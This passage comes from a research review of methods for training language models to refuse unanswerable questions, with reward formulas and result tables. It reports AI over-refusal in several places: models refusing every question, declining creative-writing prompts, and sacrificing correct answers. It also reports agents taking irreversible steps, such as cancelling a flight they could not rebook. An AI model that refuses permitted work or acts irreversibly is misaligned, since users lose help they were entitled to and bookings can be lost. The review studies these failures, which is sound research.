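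They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, a refusal earns 0.3, or 1 if it also correctly says what is missing, and an answer earns 0. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. A further point for correct formatting doesn't affect the choice between answering and refusing. On an answerable problem, guessing therefore always earns more than refusing, however unlikely the guess is to be correct.

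In practice it has to judge this. Let $u$ be the probability that the problem is unanswerable, $p$ the chance of solving it otherwise, and $s$ the average reward for refusing an unanswerable problem. Refusing pays when

$$u > \frac{1 + p}{1 + p + s}.$$

With $s = 1$, the threshold depends only modestly on how likely the model is to solve the problem, rising from one half for a problem it would certainly fail to two-thirds for one it would certainly solve.

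The table gives results on a test drawn largely from the same sources as the worked examples. The last column gives $d'$, computed from the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: missing part named | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −0.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% | 1.0 |
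| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% | 1.5 |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 1.3 |
| Both, no penalty for over-refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning on both sets of data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 1.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model when to refuse at least as well as the full method did, but without the explanations, which the model learned mainly from the worked examples. The penalty for over-refusal changed how readily the model refused, but not how well it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning on all the data, with reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, distinguished them slightly better than Abstain-R1 but reduced correct answers by ten points, so the reason to use reinforcement learning here is to preserve accuracy rather than to improve refusals.

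Training Abstain-R1 to refuse lowered its accuracy on answerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten percentage points more than Abstain-R1, but it refused almost no questions.

The gains were smaller on Abstain-QA, a held-out benchmark. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and over-refusals from 15.3% to 16.8%, so $d'$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.7. On SelfAware, another held-out set, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but Liang, Zhai and Kang report no over-refusal rate there.

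### Temporal questions: good in domain, poor outside it

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses unanswerable questions for training, but the training transfers much worse. Their dataset, TimeQA, contains questions about facts that change over time, such as who someone was married to in a given year, each with a passage that may not contain the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning examples and then trained it with GRPO. Responding "No Answer" to an unanswerable question earns 1. Answering an answerable question earns up to 2, with one point for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words. Refusing an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earns 0.

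On in-domain tests, the small model gave exactly the right response, counting correct refusals, to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024. Most of this result came from better answers. On the easier set, the small model refused only 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions and also refused 228 answerable ones. On the harder set, it refused less often than a model trained with supervised tuning.

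Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues raised the share to half, the model began refusing every question. This is unsurprising given the reward. Let $m$ be the average reward for attempting an answerable question. With the original mix, refusing everything earns an average of 0.124 and answering everything earns $0.876m$, so answering is better once $m$ exceeds about 0.14. With an even mix, refusing earns 0.5 and answering earns $0.5m$, so refusing is better unless $m$ exceeds 1, which is hard for a small model to achieve early in training. Once the model refuses everything, all the responses in a group receive the same reward, which leaves no signal for it to learn to answer again.

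The trained model almost stopped refusing questions on datasets other than TimeQA. The table shows how many unanswerable questions each version of the model refused. Zhou, Jin and colleagues made some questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, unanswerable by removing the correct option. SQuAD 2.0 asks about passages that may not contain the answer.

| Training on the easier TimeQA questions | HellaSwag (of 240) | MMLU (of 240) | SQuAD 2.0 (of 1,531) |
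|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 18 | 1,266 |
| Supervised | 43 | 28 | 1,052 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The untuned model's 1,266 refusals on SQuAD 2.0 are weak evidence that it can tell which questions are unanswerable, because it also refused 1,047 of the 1,469 answerable ones. Supervised tuning reduced the refusals of answerable questions to 665 and kept most of the justified refusals. Reinforcement learning reduced them to 4, but it also removed nearly all the justified refusals. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage, as TimeQA does, so an unfamiliar format doesn't explain the failure. The reward is a more likely cause. It doesn't penalize wrong answers, and few training questions were unanswerable, so answering almost always had a higher expected reward than refusing.

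## Which design choices help on held-out domains

The methods disagree most about questions the model partly knows. Suppose a model answers one training question ten times and gets it right three times. Each method then teaches it something different:

| Method | What the model learns from this question |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | After one attempt, a 30% chance of "I am sure"; otherwise "I am unsure" or, with replacement, a refusal |
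| R-Tuning-U, semantic entropy | If the seven wrong answers all match, entropy is 0.61, which favours answering; if they all differ, it is 1.97, which favours doubt or refusal |
| Absolute | One of the model's own correct answers |
| Confidence-Verb | A correct answer with a low-confidence opening |
| Multisample | Three correct answers and seven refusals |
| Knowledge-weighted tuning | The correct answer, at 4/11 of the full weight |
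| EliCal | A confidence score of 0.3 |
| Idk dataset, supervised | A refusal |
| Idk dataset, DPO | To prefer a refusal to a wrong answer |
| RLKF | To prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, with no refusal in the pair |
| CRaFT | A refusal, or nothing if rehearsal improves the answers or they already agree too well |
| GRAIT | A refusal, if its gradient ranks high enough |
| GeoDe | Whatever the probe predicts, or nothing if the question lies near the boundary |
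| TruthRL | To refuse for now, because an attempt earns −0.4 on average and a refusal earns 0 |

Absolute and RLKF push the model towards answering, while the Idk dataset and CRaFT push it towards refusing. Published results therefore differ partly because some tuned models answer more readily than others. A fair comparison has to separate this tendency from how well each model chooses which questions to refuse.

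### Published results on one footing

Many results can be compared using the refusal rate together with precision on answered questions. Refusing at random doesn't change this precision on average, so a tuned model should have higher precision than the untuned model, and the gap should be larger the more it refuses.

Natural Questions is the most common held-out test. Each cell below gives the refusal rate and then the answered precision, in per cent. The refusal rate includes every response that graders counted as neither correct nor wrong, so it can be above zero even after ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were trained on TriviaQA, and the Llama 3.1 models were trained on CRAG.

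| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 / 29 | 0 / 40 | – |
| Untuned, refusal prompt | 41 / 35 | 30 / 45 | 7 / 47 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32 / 27 | 31 / 30 | 0 / 31 |
| Replacement, correctness labels | 56 / 37 | 57 / 40 | 32 / 38 |
| CRaFT | 62 / 41 | 54 / 41 | – |
| GRAIT | 30 / 30 | 39 / 36 | – |
| RLKF | – | – | 29 / 47 |
| TruthRL | – | – | 25 / 59 |

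In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3, replacement and CRaFT both refuse more than half of the questions, yet their precision on the questions they answer is about the same as the untuned model's, which refuses none. A refusal prompt gives higher precision with fewer refusals. The tuned models' refusals probably remove weak answers, but only enough to offset the precision lost in fine-tuning.

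The result is better for Llama 2, whose precision rises from 29% to 37% with replacement and 41% with CRaFT, compared with 35% with the prompt. On ARC-c, the held-out science questions, tuning also beats the prompt for both models. Llama 3's precision is 81% untuned, 82% with the prompt, 83% with replacement and 85% with CRaFT, and it refuses the most questions with the prompt.

CRaFT and replacement can be compared reasonably fairly because they share a base model, a pool of questions and a ratio of refusals to answers, although their resulting refusal rates differ. GRAIT's figures come from LoRA training and CRaFT's from full training, so the table provides little evidence of how those two methods compare.

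Comparing TruthRL with CRaFT is even less reliable, since the base model, training data, prompts and grading all differ. Even the refusal prompt produces a refusal rate of 30% for one Llama model and 7% for a closely related one. In the last column, TruthRL and R-Tuning share a base model, but only TruthRL's model reasons before it answers.

### Source of the label

The best-supported choice is to take labels from the model that will be trained. Refusal got worse with mislabelled refusals in Kang and colleagues' control experiment and with labels from another model in the Idk experiments. Kang and colleagues also found that the principle applies to reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also received −3, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When it received 0, so that guessing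 had a positive expected reward only above 60% accuracy, the model refused more.

Reward models also have a default score for unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. The models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones, if all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and low scores if those examples were all wrong.

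This suggested a way to improve long responses. They trained one reward model on text from GPT-3.5 and another on text from Llama 2 7B, the model they were going to tune. Llama's own text about unfamiliar subjects was mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to be sceptical there. The table gives the share of facts that were true in the tuned model's responses:

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
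|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama's text | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models wrote about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. However, Kang and colleagues deliberately drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training data, so their results show how a model handles unfamiliar questions of a familiar type, but not how it handles a new domain.

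No clear evidence favours correctness, agreement or a probe for measuring what the model knows. An and Xu found that neither correctness nor agreement was consistently better on held-out datasets, and probe labels without filtering were barely better than R-Tuning's.

The number of refusals can matter more than which questions receive them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* compared R-Tuning as a warm-up before reinforcement learning with a version that put refusals on a random 30% of the training questions. The random version led to better results. The paper attributes this to the R-Tuning model's high refusal rate after its warm-up, about 60% compared with about 30% for the other model, which reinforcement learning couldn't correct.

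### Graded or binary signal

The cleanest evidence that a graded signal helps is still Yang and colleagues' comparison of Confidence-Verb with Absolute. Confidence-Verb did better on held-out search queries but not on multiple-choice questions.

Training a model to output a number also lets a user choose the cut-off later, but nobody knows the right cut-off for a new domain. The cut-off chosen on arithmetic in the RLKF experiments was useless on GSM8K, and EliCal needed graded questions from each test dataset to set its cut-off.

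### Training objective

Comparisons between supervised tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning are the hardest to interpret, because each method produces a different refusal rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove this difference in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They let the model from before refusal training answer every question, then withhold the answers that a separate confidence estimate scores lowest. They withhold exactly as many answers as the trained model refuses, and compare the error rates of the two models' remaining answers.

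They also split the result into two parts. Let $c$ be the share of questions attempted, $r_0$ the error rate before any refusals, and $r$ the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is one minus answered precision. Then

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of attempted questions.

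Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training it refuses 30 questions, including 24 of those 40, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 24/30, or 0.8. Among the 70 it still answers, training corrects five answers and spoils two, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 3/70. That leaves 40 − 24 − 3 = 13 errors in 70 answers, or 18.6%, which matches the formula.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's refusals fell on questions the starting model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% when answers were withheld using the starting model's log-probabilities, and 84.6% using its semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage was in $G_{\text{ans}}$, which averaged about 5%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the answers, but semantic entropy on the starting model was just as good for choosing which questions to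 refuse.

One method trains models for accuracy alone, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then uses a probe on their hidden states to decide which answers to withhold. At matched refusal rates, its precision on answered questions was on average 1.5 points higher than TruthRL's, 8.1 points higher than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points higher than that of UCPO, another reinforcement learning method. The lead over TruthRL is slight, with wins in 17 of 27 comparisons, but the leads over the other two are large enough to matter.

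The method also lets a developer change the refusal rate without retraining, by adjusting the probe's cut-off. TruthRL's refusal rate hardly changed in these experiments, even after retraining with different rewards for refusing, although it changed considerably in Wei and colleagues' own experiments. But in a new domain, the developer would have to choose the cut-off without graded answers, and the probe might not transfer. The experiment avoids the first problem by matching the methods' refusal rates.

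These results may also explain part of reinforcement learning's lead in An and Xu's held-out comparison, because the models trained with reinforcement learning evaluated their answers after writing them, which is close to withholding answers already written.

Knowing the training objective isn't enough to predict its effect on refusal. Becker and colleagues tested the published stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on their biography test. The model refused 9 of the 500 requests after supervised tuning, 200 after DPO, and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The share of supported claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%. Yet *AbstentionBench* found that the same kind of reinforcement learning made Tülu 3 decline less often when it should have. Differences in the data or in the tests could each explain the conflicting results. The evidence on held-out domains shows that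 reinforcement learning improves the quality of answers, but it doesn't clearly show that any objective teaches refusal.

### Data filtering

Leaving out borderline questions gives a small gain. When An and colleagues kept only the questions farthest from the probe's boundary, their models improved on every held-out dataset. Keeping only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers gave part of that benefit. CRaFT's filter, which sorts questions by certainty, looks less useful once refusal rates are taken into account. Used alone, it gave both Llama models an answered precision of 35% on Natural Questions, below the 37% and 40% of plain replacement, although it kept more correct answers.

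In Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues filter single claims instead of whole questions. Their training data is 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, which cover requests of every sort, so their factual tests are a change of domain. For each factual claim in a training response, a larger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradiction. The larger model then rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

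They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B on the original responses. WildHalu asks about 500 varied entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The counts of unsupported claims follow from the published percentages:

| Test | Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
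| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | Ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |

On biographies, the model dropped about 7,000 unsupported claims and about 2,500 supported ones, which is a good trade-off for most purposes. On WildHalu, it dropped 1,300 unsupported claims and 1,900 supported ones. The filter made the model omit more claims in both cases, which helps less where most of its claims were already correct.

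UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones about false premises or invented things, lets us check whether the model also became better at telling them apart. The two classes are equal in size, so the refusal rate on answerable questions follows from the published precision and recall:

| Test | Ordinary: unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | $d'$ | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | $d'$ |
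|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 12% | 1.4 | 64% | 23% | 1.1 |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 12% | 1.0 | 66% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Search queries with invented words | 51% | 24% | 0.7 | 79% | 47% | 0.9 |

Discrimination fell on one test, stayed level on another and rose on the third. Becker and colleagues report a higher F1 score for refusals on all three, but a model that starts out refusing too little can raise its F1 just by refusing more. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and most of these asked for creative writing, where such caution makes no sense. Claim filtering is therefore a trade-off that is worthwhile mainly where the model makes many errors.

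### Label refresh

Fu and colleagues showed that refreshing labels helps when a model is learning new facts, but they tested on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The TruthRL experiment with fixed labels included held-out datasets, but it also changed the reward for refusing.

CRaFT's rehearsal filter removes questions whose labels are likely to become outdated during training. On Natural Questions, a held-out dataset, using the filter alone raised Llama 2's precision on answered questions from 37% to 40% and its refusal rate from 56% to 63%. Llama 3's precision stayed at 40%, while its refusal rate rose from 57% to 61%. The only clear effect in these held-out results is that the models refused more often.

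### Breadth of training domains

Questions can warrant refusal for different reasons, and a model that handles one may fail on another. *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which it sorts into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Its main score is recall, the share of these questions that a model declines to answer outright. Another language model grades the responses, and it agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample.

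The benchmark tested 20 released models from 2025 and earlier, none of them tuned specifically to refuse questions they couldn't answer. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing details. Increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Training on reasoning problems lowered abstention recall on the benchmark by an average of 24% for two models, compared with the versions they started from. Recall fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. Giving one of these models more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

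The same weakness appears in newer models that act through software tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, so that an agent should carry out one and stop at the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50%. Some agents, for example, cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't rebook it. Models' skill at carrying out the tasks was largely unrelated to how well they recognized when to stop.

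Both benchmarks show that general training leaves gaps, and refusal training on a narrow set of examples often fails to fill them. For example, Zhou, Jin and colleagues' model, trained on temporal questions, almost stopped refusing on other datasets. How well refusal training generalizes can also depend on the cause of the model's errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a Llama model trained to refuse questions where its wrong answers had no real link to the subject refused 82% of new questions of that kind. A model trained instead on wrong answers that drew on real associations refused only 23.5% of them.

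Whether a model refuses can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the subject of the question. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". Without the instruction at test time, its accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero. Any held-out result that keeps the training prompt may therefore overstate how well refusal transfers.

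*DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of questions with retrieved documents, includes two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned with a method called Trust-Align, outside the setting that method was designed for:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Answered precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 60.5% |
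| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% |

The last column covers answerable questions only. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between answering and refusing but does not improve that trade-off. This may be too favorable, because if every question not attempted counts as a refusal, $d'$ falls from about 1.6 to 1.1 for the smaller model and from 1.9 to 1.1 for the larger one. Refusing also had no consistent effect on precision, so the models gave up more than half of their correct answers without becoming more reliable on the questions they still answered.

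Broader training helps in some cases. When trained on a mix of five datasets and tested on a sixth, R-Tuning did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at all three model sizes. Liang, Zhai and Kang report that Abstain-R1 refused more unanswerable questions than its base model across eight domains, and that its accuracy on answerable ones was about the same or slightly better.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who changed the documents that accompany a question. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary replacement, which they call R-Tuning, and compared it with a version that saw irrelevant documents during training. That version still learned to answer known questions and refuse unknown ones. A third version also trained on examples that mixed relevant and irrelevant documents, always with the correct answer as the target. Each cell gives the refusal rate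 and then the answered precision, in per cent:

| Documents at test time | Untuned | R-Tuning | Irrelevant documents in training | Both kinds in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 41 | 19 / 40 | 10 / 45 | 2 / 41 |
| Ten irrelevant | 36 / 17 | 72 / 29 | 42 / 58 | 6 / 44 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0 / 86 | 7 / 85 | 23 / 84 | 0 / 83 |

When given only irrelevant documents, R-Tuning's refusals depended little on what the model knew. It refused 68% of the known questions and about 76% of the unknown ones, the latter calculated from the published rates. The model trained with irrelevant documents refused 27% and 58%, respectively, and answered about a third of all questions correctly, compared with 8% for R-Tuning.

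But when a document contained the answer, that model refused 23% of the questions and answered 64% correctly, compared with 86% for the untuned model. Training on both kinds of document fixed this problem and almost eliminated refusals everywhere. The mixed data contained a smaller share of refusals, which may explain the change better than the variety of documents does.

The same confound affects Yang and colleagues' experiment, which added MMLU questions to broaden the training data. This raised Multisample's honesty score on MMLU but left it with heavy over-refusal. In both cases, training examples that resembled the test helped the model tell which questions it could answer, but their mix of answers and refusals also changed how readily it refused. None of these experiments varies the number of domains while keeping the amount of data and the share of refusals fixed. The evidence so far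 shows that it helps to cover the situations in which people will use the model, with a trade-off that depends on the mix of answers and refusals.
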